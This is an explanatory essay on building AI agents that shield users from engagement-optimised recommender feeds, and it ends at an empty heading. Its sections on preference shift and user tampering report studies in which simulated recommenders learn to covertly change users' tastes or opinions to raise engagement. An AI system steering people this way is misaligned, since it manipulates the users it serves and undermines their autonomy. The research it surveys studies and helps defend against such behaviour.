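# AI agents that protect users from manipulative recommender systems: can they work, and how would one be built?

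## Engagement-optimised feeds and the idea of an agent on the user's side

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees in a feed, an online shop or a video site. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix soon followed, but social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s (Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Almost all large social platforms now rank items mainly by engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.

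A user-side agent is an AI program that acts between the platform and one person, on that person's instructions and without needing the platform's consent. It might reorder the feed, hide parts of it, or fetch items the platform did not offer. Most current designs use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and can follow instructions and judge content described in plain language.

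### How a feed is made

A large platform holds far more posts than it can score each time someone opens the app, so it narrows them down in stages. X, formerly Twitter, has made the stages of its system public. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January 2026, and the documentation that X (2026) updated in May describes each stage.

First the software collects candidate posts. It takes recent posts from the accounts a person follows, then adds posts from other accounts. To find these, one model converts the person's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the person's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. The remaining posts, called the candidate set, are available for ranking.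 Narayanan says there are usually a few hundred.

Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. X's model covers fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting the author and reporting the post. It learns from records of past behaviour, so its predictions in effect reflect how similar people responded to similar posts.

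The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

Liking and sharing carry positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting carry negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author, the posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. X's documentation gives no values for the weights, but leaked Facebook documents show how widely such weights can vary. In 2018 Facebook counted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

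To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10, and a press of the "not interested" button −20. The two candidates for the top of one person's feed are a friend's guide to fixing a bicycle brake and a sneering post about cyclists. This person tends to reply to posts like the second one late at night and wish the next morning that they had never opened them.

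| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Sneering post | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 + 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.45 |

The sneering post scores more than twice as high as the guide, although the person is four times as likely to like the guide and four times as likely to reject the sneer. The reply term causes this result. With a reply weight of 6 instead of 10, the guide would score higher, 0.16 to 0.13. The score leaves out regret because the person takes no action that records it. Real feeds can show the same gap between ranking and preference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected.

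Platforms have other evidence, such as surveys and thumbs-down buttons, but rely on it less because there is so little of it. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches because they had orders of magnitude more of them than of explicit ratings. He objects that watching and scrolling are quick, half-automatic reactions, so a system that learns from them favours whatever holds attention in the moment. When Twitter released an earlier version of its formula in 2023, he wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that it was good to see that the formula included no prediction of lingering. X's 2026 list does include one, but its weight is unknown.

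### The feedback loop

Each response to a feed becomes training data for later rankings. If the person in the example replies to the sneering post, the model may raise its estimate that they will reply to similar posts, say from 0.08 to 0.10. The score of those posts then rises from 0.45 to 0.65, so they appear higher and are more likely to draw another reply. The brake guide may meanwhile sit below the point where the person stops scrolling, and the model gets no evidence in favour of a post that nobody sees. Engineers try to correct for this by separating real interest from the effect of a high position. They also show people some unfamiliar material to test for new interests, and TikTok does so more than most platforms.

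The feedback loop also involves other users. Because the model compares similar users, one person's replies change what strangers see. People who post also watch how much engagement they get, and Narayanan cites research finding that US politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. The pool of posts to be ranked therefore changes even while the ranking formula stays the same. Narayanan considers it a false choice to ask whether users or algorithms make Twitter negative, since each influences the other. He adds that researchers are still far from being able to observe the whole process.

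An engagement-optimised feed can promote harmful posts even if nobody at the company wants it to. Facebook introduced its 2018 ranking weights under the name "meaningful social interactions", saying it aimed to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. By 2019 it had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach. In response, it cut the weight on reshares but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this again rewarded divisive posts, though no leaked document shows whether it did.

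A feed can also change what people want, which researchers call preference shift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models this mathematically. It represents a person's tastes at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the item the person chooses as another list, *x*ₜ. The value of the engagement is the product *u*ₜᵀ*x*ₜ, which is large when the item fits the person's tastes. A recommender designed for long-term engagement tries to maximise the sum of these products over many steps.

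It can raise that total by finding items that suit the person's present tastes, or by showing items that move *u*ₜ towards tastes that are easier to serve, perhaps because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. Because the total does not distinguish between the two methods, a system that learns by trial and error to increase it may find the second without any engineer having thought of it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes this as unintended learned behaviour, which the designers' decisions affect only indirectly.

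In a study by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed a whole group of simulated users towards the same tastes. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The simulation relied on an assumed model of how tastes change, and the researchers noted that no one had yet measured how much of this happens on real platforms.

### Chollet's loop and his remedy

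François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library for machine learning, drew a much darker conclusion from the same loop. In March 2018 Facebook was being criticised because a political data firm, Cambridge Analytica, had improperly acquired information on 50 million of its users. Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in a Twitter thread reported by Nautilus that the loss of privacy was less worrying than the news feed as a "psychological control vector". He published an essay, "What Worries Me About AI", on 28 March. In the summary on his website, Chollet tells developers to stop using AI to manipulate their users and to give it to them as "a tool to gain greater agency over their circumstances".

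Chollet explained his reasoning in a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *François Chollet*. A feed's operator can observe a person's state of mind through the data the person leaves behind, and predict how they would react to different content. The operator can then show the content that moves the person in a chosen direction, observe the effect, and repeat. Software can do this continuously to entire populations.

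In Chollet's example, the feed chooses who sees a person's political posts. It shows views that the controller favours to people who will like them, and views that the controller wants to suppress to opponents, who attack them. After enough of this, the person reconsiders the views that were attacked, or drops them.

He presented this as something a company or a totalitarian government could do, and said that the algorithms at the time had no explicit political goal. But he said that maximising engagement already produced "very dangerous dynamics", because fabricated stories can be as outrageous as their makers like and so attract more clicks than true ones.

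Prediction looks like the weakest step in the larger argument. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. Narayanan takes these figures to mean that individuals are hard to predict, and that recommenders are powerful mainly in the aggregate. If he is right, Chollet's worry about whole populations is more plausible than his account of software steering a single mind.

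Chollet's remedy was to let users set the objective function, the quantity the system maximises. A person could ask YouTube to maximise how fast they learn about a subject, taking accuracy into account. He wanted users to state their goals rather than adjust technical controls, and to switch to a different algorithm if they felt the current one was manipulating them. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that a "learning" setting would still depend on somebody's decisions about what counts as learning. Fridman had learned a good deal from a documentary about flat-Earth theory, but other viewers might learn nothing from it. Chollet replied that this was mostly a problem of interface design. That seems too quick, since a better interface would still need a definition of learning.

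The remedy also depended on the platforms, which would have to offer the setting. Chollet thought that this would probably never happen.

### Moving the objective outside the platform

Most of the improvements that Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon proposed also depended on the platforms to make them. In an essay for the effective altruism community, they argued that recommenders should serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They imagined a system that let people describe long-term goals in ordinary language and use a monthly summary to set the share of their time that should go to politics, sport or education. They also noted that Facebook already let people adjust the news feed in detail, but that almost nobody did so because of the effort involved.

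A conversation with Vendrov led to a proposal for a "guardian AI", a wrapper around an existing feed that would shift the feed's objective towards the person's longer-term wellbeing. Twitter would show fewer pointless arguments, YouTube would supply mathematics lectures without drifting into popular science clips, and a short visit to TikTok would stay short. The platform's recommender would keep running underneath, so the person would still benefit from its ability to find good items among millions. How a program could measure a person's wellbeing with very little input from them remained an open question. One reader objected to the name and would have preferred "servant". The choice of word matters because a guardian might overrule the person it protects. A user-side agent acts on the user's instructions, so it is closer to a servant.

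In *InstructAgent*, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) built such an agent and tested it on recorded data. They replaced the usual "user-platform" arrangement, in which people face the recommender directly, with a "user-agent-platform" one, in which an agent stands between them as a shield. The platform sends its ranked list, and an LLM reads the person's written instruction, gathers background knowledge about it and reorders the list to fit. A further check compares the new list with the old one, because LLMs sometimes invent entries. A fuller version keeps a profile of the person and updates it only from that person's own history and feedback. Across four datasets drawn from Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp, this version beat the best earlier methods by an average of 16.6 per cent on standard measures of ranking quality. The result concerns plausible requests and past choices, because an LLM wrote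 the instructions from users' reviews and no one used the agent on a live feed.

Re-ranking only reorders items that the platform has already selected, so if the platform sends ten recent films, re-ranking cannot produce an old one. Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, tested a way round this on a public set of film ratings, with a simple recommender standing in for the platform. The task was to list ten films, five from 1989 or earlier and five from later years. The stand-in platform and an agent that only re-ranked its lists failed every time, while Sato's agent succeeded for 68 of 100 users. It picks a promising film, opens that film's page out of the user's sight, and adds the recommendations there to its pool, repeating this up to eight times before choosing the final ten. The platform only has to serve its ordinary pages. Sato's earlier user-side recommenders needed a label on every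 item, such as its genre or popularity, but the new agent's LLM can usually estimate these from its training.

Other researchers use similar terms for systems that rely more on platforms' cooperation. The "user agent" in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) sends a person's request to several participating platforms and ranks their responses. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu and Wang (2026) expect LLM assistants to let people inspect and correct the profiles that services hold on them, and carry those profiles between services. A user-side agent can use such cooperation where it exists, but it must also work for people whose platforms offer none.

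### The jobs an agent has to do

Whether all this is harder than building the recommender in the first place is a matter of dispute. The work itself falls into seven jobs, and a failure in an early one spoils those that come after it:

1. deciding what to guard against, which takes a definition of manipulation that leaves ordinary influence alone
2. learning what the user wants, including where that differs from what the user clicks on
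3. reaching the feed, in a browser or on a phone, with some person or organisation responsible for running the agent
4. judging posts against the user's wishes, quickly and cheaply enough to keep up with scrolling
5. changing the feed, whether by moving, hiding, labelling or adding items
6. withstanding the responses of platforms, posters and organised groups
7. measuring whether the user is any better off.

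## Deciding what counts as manipulation

A builder first has to decide which influences the agent should act against. Every feed influences its readers, so an agent that blocked all influence would have nothing left to show. The usual approach is to target hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the person cannot see. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that the field's most influential definition of manipulation is hidden influence, but warns that secrecy is only a proxy for manipulation and sometimes misleads.

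### Four tests

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition of manipulation. It identified four properties that existing definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Its main concern was manipulation that a system learns without its designers intending it.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects that runs from the system's decisions to its reward. If a path leads from a recommendation to a person's tastes, and from there to later clicks, the recommender has an incentive to change those tastes. It may still never do so if it has too little data or training to learn that changing them increases its reward.

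A system has intent, in this sense, if an observer can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. It doesn't need to have a mind. This test separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a random recommendation that happens to upset someone. Researchers disagree about how to measure intent. One proposal is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence, but an outsider cannot do this to a platform's recommender.

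Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and Chan's group argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. It is hard to say what a person must know. Few people understand how a feed ranks posts, so on a strict reading almost every recommendation is covert. Asking people whether a system changed them does not resolve this either, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

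The paper takes up a comparative definition of harm, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires estimating what would have happened without the action and deciding what "better off" means. Some influence that bypasses deliberation seems beneficial. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people do not bother to change it. Critics reply that such a default still overrides people's judgement.

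### Three cases

The tests give different results for a post written to provoke angry replies, a true but upsetting news report, and a run of harmless videos that keeps someone up until 3 a.m.

| Test | Outrage-bait post | Upsetting news report | Videos until 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, because angry replies raise its score | Yes, if people reply to it or linger on it | Yes, because each extra video adds watch time |
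| Intent | Unclear: the model may only predict replies | Unclear: the model may only predict replies | More plausible if the system trains on long-term engagement |
| Covertness | The anger is visible, but the reason for showing the post is not | The content is plain, but the reason for showing it is not | Each video is visible, but the pattern of selection is not |
| Harm | Likely, if the person regrets reading it | Distress, weighed against being informed | Lost sleep, which no single video causes |

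Incentive, intent and covertness hardly distinguish outrage bait from a news report. A recommender trained on replies may rank both highly because people reply to both. Only harm separates them, and what counts as harm depends on what the user values.

Checking whether content is true does not reliably identify manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling them about recent crashes. Every statement is true, but the selection gives a false impression of the risk. A feed could mislead a nervous flyer in the same way with accurate news reports. An agent that simply removed upsetting material, however, would also remove material that isn't manipulative. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a system designed to reduce anger might suppress anger that people have good reason to feel, such as anger at genocide or at the failure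 to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

The late-night videos show why judging posts one at a time is not enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each video lasts three minutes and the person starts at 11 p.m. To be still watching at 3 a.m., they must choose to continue 80 times. If the chance of continuing after each video is 95 per cent, the chance of reaching 3 a.m. is under 2 per cent. If a better-chosen sequence raises the chance of continuing to 99 per cent, the chance of reaching 3 a.m. rises to about 45 per cent. A difference of four percentage points per video, too small to notice in any one of them, can therefore make the person far more likely to stay up until 3 a.m.

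The harm therefore lies in the selection and the order. A recommender cannot make someone addicted in a single step, as the 2023 paper points out, but one that optimises over many steps might be able to. For example, it might steer people into a long series that they keep watching because they have already spent time on it. An agent has to track the whole session to detect this.

### Preference shift and the problem of a baseline

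Some influence builds up over months and changes what a person wants. Measuring how far a feed has shifted someone's preferences requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues (2022) valued the same choices twice, once by the person's current tastes and once by the tastes the person would have had under some trusted alternative to the feed.

As before, *u*ₜᵀ*x*ₜ is the value of an engagement, given the person's tastes *u*ₜ and the chosen item *x*ₜ. Let *s*ₜ be the person's tastes under the trusted alternative. The distance between the two courses of development is

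D = the expected sum over time of (*u*ₜᵀ*x*ₜ − *s*ₜᵀ*x*ₜ).

A large D means that the person is choosing things they would otherwise have valued much less.

As an invented example, suppose a person's interest in bicycle repair is 0.8 and their interest in arguments about cyclists is 0.2, written (0.8, 0.2). After a month of the feed, their tastes are (0.4, 0.9). They then open a post described as (0, 1), meaning it is all argument and no repair. Its value is 0.9 by their present tastes and 0.2 by their original ones, a gap of 0.7. But a month of randomly chosen posts might have moved their tastes to (0.7, 0.5) anyway. Measured against those tastes, the gap is only 0.4. The measured shift therefore depends on which tastes serve as the baseline.

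Carroll and colleagues tried both baselines. They called the first, a person's original preferences, very crude because it treats all change as suspect and would reward a system for keeping people as they are. For the second, they wanted to know how tastes would develop if people could see all the available content and fully control their own development. Since no such people exist, the researchers substituted a recommender that picks content at random.

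They tested the method on simulated users:

| Recommender | Value by the tastes people ended up with | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but people with their original tastes would have put a slightly negative value on what it led them to choose. Adding the penalty made that value positive and cut engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised system's high scores in the last two columns are partly built in, because the researchers trained it on those two measures. They also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would increase engagement.

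Random selection is a questionable stand-in for having no recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as other possible baselines. Each leads to a different answer about what counts as manipulation, and the choice can hide a political judgement. If people would have become more polarised without the recommender, a system that keeps them close to that baseline will help to polarise them.

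Estimating how tastes change is also harder for a user-side agent. The researchers used 7,500 simulated histories produced by a mixture of recommenders, while an agent on one person's device has only one history, which the platform's own recommender shaped.

### Simulated recommenders that learn to change people

A recommender that only predicts the next click may still have an incentive to change its users, though a company might argue otherwise. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that such a system can do better either by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. This incentive is hidden if the training method keeps the system from responding to it. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the stated goal stays the same.

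The researchers demonstrated this with a method that trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to have made its users more predictable scores well and so survives, without having to plan ahead.

In their simulated news service, people became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and those who disliked the top article tended to leave. Recommenders trained with the selection method became accurate sooner, but their users' interests also changed faster and further. Only recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time produced this extra change, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit these effects. The researchers tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but failed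 in the news simulation.

The simulation assumed that articles change people, so it cannot show how much they do in reality, but it illustrates a possible risk in training. Companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their recommenders and keep the versions that perform best. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this process could favour long-term manipulation even when each version optimises a short-term measure.

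Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a stricter definition of the behaviour. User tampering is learnable if a recommender can increase its reward by changing a person's opinions. A recommender exploits user tampering if it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect later opinions. This definition does not require anyone to decide which opinions are good. But to apply it to a real platform, someone would have to repeat the training in that imaginary world, so it is of little direct use to a person outside the company.

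Their simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, who each received 30 recommendations from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, a simplified version of a result from field research on Twitter. Each such article therefore raised the user's chance of later clicking on an article from their own side, up to 75 per cent.

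The recommender learned by trial and error to work in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested a left-wing user's reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. After that it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user was now much more likely to click. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped, but not with the centrist user, since nothing it showed would change that user. A simple strategy without deliberate tampering earned similar rewards, but repeated training kept producing the polarising one.

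An agent that judged the second stage post by post would see a feed offering someone a wider range of opinion. As with the late-night videos, it would have to look at the sequence to detect the problem.

### What happens on real feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* is the best-designed comparison of what people engage with on real feeds and what they say they want. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

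The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers varied in the chronological timeline. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt worse about the other political side after reading the engagement-ranked tweets (0.17 SD). They liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but liked the political ones less than the chronological timeline's political tweets (0.18 SD).

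The researchers then ranked the roughly twenty tweets by what each person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. An agent that follows stated preferences may therefore need a rule for cases where the person has no preference.

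Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap in people's broader values. They studied 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, and compared the values each person said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted.

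Replies may explain this. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched them much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so people who argue with posts they dislike may be shown more of them. The researchers have not tested this cause directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

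Both studies show that feeds select material that people say they do not want or that conflicts with their values, but not that feeds change people in any lasting way. Researchers working with Meta looked for such changes in experiments on its platforms Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They reduced reshared posts, showed less from like-minded sources, removed political advertisements or restored chronological order. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the four changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes, including affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

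These results are evidence against the claim that a few months of algorithmic ranking strongly alters political attitudes. But the experiments changed only some users' feeds while everyone else kept posting for the usual algorithm, so they could not measure how ranking changes what people write. Most participants had also used the algorithmic feed for years, so switching it off might have come too late to undo its effects.

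X lets people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, which allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to examine the second possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users, 4,965 according to Nature Asia, to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

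Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved some of their opinions in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following those activists after it was switched off. The experiment had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take longer than a few weeks to change.

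This asymmetry may explain the earlier null results, though Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also differed in their users, content and ranking. It weakens the case for using a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. If the algorithm has influenced whom a person follows, a chronological list of posts from those accounts preserves some of that influence.

It is unclear whether X manipulated these people. Their opinions shifted, and they probably did not know why, but the experiment does not show that the recommender promoted conservative posts in order to change anyone's mind. Some participants might also welcome the change if they learned of it. A builder who treated every such shift as manipulation would be taking a political position on the user's behalf.

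### The case for doubt

Vendrov and Nixon, whose proposals for better recommenders were described earlier, originally wrote that recommender software was extremely addictive and harmed relationships, thinking and politics. In October 2021 they added a note calling the evidence for specific harms "quite weak and speculative". Vendrov told the critic who had prompted the note that he had come to this view over the previous year. The critic had also argued that without a clear problem, nobody can know whether a given change will help or hurt. Vendrov answered that some changes would probably be good in any case, including several he had already proposed and giving researchers access to recommenders' internals.

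Other researchers also doubt that algorithms are mostly to blame. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* reports that online echo chambers are smaller than offline ones, and that digital media may increase perceived polarisation more than actual polarisation. Milli and colleagues note that many people who watch extreme channels on YouTube reach them through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests these viewers were looking for the channels.

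Vendrov's concession came before the studies of Twitter and X described above. There is now stronger evidence that engagement ranking can promote political posts that people say they do not want, and that X's algorithm shifted some political opinions within seven weeks. Neither finding shows that these systems cause addiction or damage people's thinking. The evidence is therefore better for building an agent to give people more of what they ask for than for building one to protect their minds.

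### Working definitions for a builder

The simplest definition counts certain kinds of post as manipulation, such as bait written to make people angry. An agent can apply this definition to each item as it arrives. But the definition misses the late-night videos and the polarising sequence in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, and it may wrongly include news that is upsetting for good reason.

Defining manipulation as hidden influence protects people's ability to consent. This definition suits an agent that explains why a post has appeared, as far as anyone outside the platform can tell. But so much of how a feed works is hidden that the definition covers nearly everything. It also leaves out influence that people can see but still fail to resist, as when someone who knows how autoplay works may still stay up until 3 a.m. watching.

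Some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. With this definition, the builder doesn't have to decide which changes in users are good. But the definition would also cover a program that chooses mathematics exercises to help a student learn faster, and a recommender that a person has asked to get them interested in mathematics.

A definition based on preference shift covers slow changes that no single post reveals. However, applying it requires a long record and a defensible baseline, and it does not distinguish a welcome new hobby from an unwelcome obsession. It can also miss harm that leaves tastes unchanged, such as lost sleep in a person who still likes the same videos.

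The remaining option is to define the target as a departure from what the person says they want. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. They note that a platform has a conflict of interest, since it may lose money by respecting the answer. An agent that works for the user need not have that conflict. This definition can handle all three cases, because the person can ask for less bait, keep the upsetting news, and set a bedtime.

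Testing whether a feed matches the user's wishes does not identify manipulation as such, because a feed can depart from those wishes through simple error. The test also allows a user to ask for a one-sided feed, or for something an agent should refuse. Its most serious gap is that it can miss influence that has already succeeded. If months of recommendations have changed what a user wants, the user may sincerely ask the agent for more of the same.

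## Finding out what the user wants the agent to do

An agent that checks a feed against its user's wishes has to learn those wishes. The easiest source to use is the record of what the person has clicked on and watched. Platforms already rely on that record, but it can mislead even someone who is trying only to serve the user's interests.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries only to make its users happy but judges their happiness by what they do. The platform resembles the host in the paper's opening example. A guest at a party empties a bowl of potato crisps almost without noticing. The considerate host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping the host would move it.

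The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next item automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- *W* is the value of what the person would otherwise be doing
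- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants more
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call its "moreishness"

At first the reflective self gets something out of the visit. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W*. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs *W*, because the person gains nothing and gives up the time. Adding the phases together gives

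session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform altogether.

Here is an invented example in which *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
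| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce eight-item sessions, but one is worth four times as much to the user as the other. Someone who sees only session length cannot tell them apart. The last feed has the longest sessions and is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when *p* is the only thing the platform can vary, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero net value. If *p* rises any further, a user who had been among the platform's most active abruptly quits.

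An agent shouldn't remove every gripping video. If the more gripping videos are also better, so that *v* rises by 0.8 × *p*, the best value of *p* is 0.5. This gives a net value of 6, compared with 5 for a feed with no gripping videos.

The model applies to user-side agents too. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed according to its user's activity, and conclude that without further information it would have to favour whatever produced the most engagement. An agent that learns only from clicks therefore has this problem even if it works for the user. The model simplifies by assuming that items come at random from a fixed mix and that people can predict how much they will get out of a visit. But inferring what people want from their behaviour is hard even without these assumptions.

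### What happens when an LLM serves the history

An LLM can read what a video is about, so it might make better use of a person's history than a count of clicks does. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the YouTube viewing of US adults in 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed each person's history and recorded the 30 videos that YouTube offered in the sidebar at each step. The researchers gave an LLM summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 candidates, and told it to rank the candidates by how well they matched the person's recent viewing.

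Their main results cover 5,965 right-leaning sessions, because the data contained far fewer left-leaning ones. For each of several kinds of video, they calculated how often a video of that kind ranked above one outside that kind. A random order scores 0.50.

YouTube's own order scored 0.51 for videos on the topics that dominated the person's history, and the LLMs raised this to between 0.57 and 0.61. The LLMs also tied the recommendations more closely to the political leaning of that history, raising the score for videos that shared it from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.71.

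For extremist or conspiratorial videos, YouTube scored 0.48. Two of the three models raised the score, GPT-4o-mini to 0.61 and Qwen3.8 to 0.62. The share of such videos among the top five recommendations, weighted by position, rose from 20 to 35 per cent, so people who had watched them before got more of them. The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.50, not clearly different from YouTube. A much simpler method, which measures how similar the videos' texts are, scored 0.68, so the problem comes from matching videos to the user's history and can occur without an LLM.

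The researchers re-ranked recorded lists, and nobody watched the re-ranked versions. Their labels for extremist and conspiratorial content were also rough. In a test, human judges agreed with only 62 per cent of their classifier's flags. Even so, the findings are strong evidence against the idea that an agent protects people by matching recommendations to their history more closely than the platform does. A person's history reflects earlier recommendations as well as their tastes. An agent that matched the histories of the X users described earlier would treat even the follows that the algorithm had prompted as evidence of what those users wanted.

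An agent working from a history must also decide what counts as similar. In a separate test, Ghasemian and colleagues built artificial histories, each about a single topic from one political side. The candidates covered either the same topic from the opposite side or other topics from the same side. The LLMs mostly favored the same topic for abortion and immigration, but for elections they tended to favor the same side, without being prompted to.

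The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of topics and views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political content. The score for such content fell to between 0.24 and 0.43, below that of YouTube's own order. Most of the improvement in matching people's interests was lost, but the new order still matched them at least as well as YouTube's did.

### What a one-line instruction leaves out

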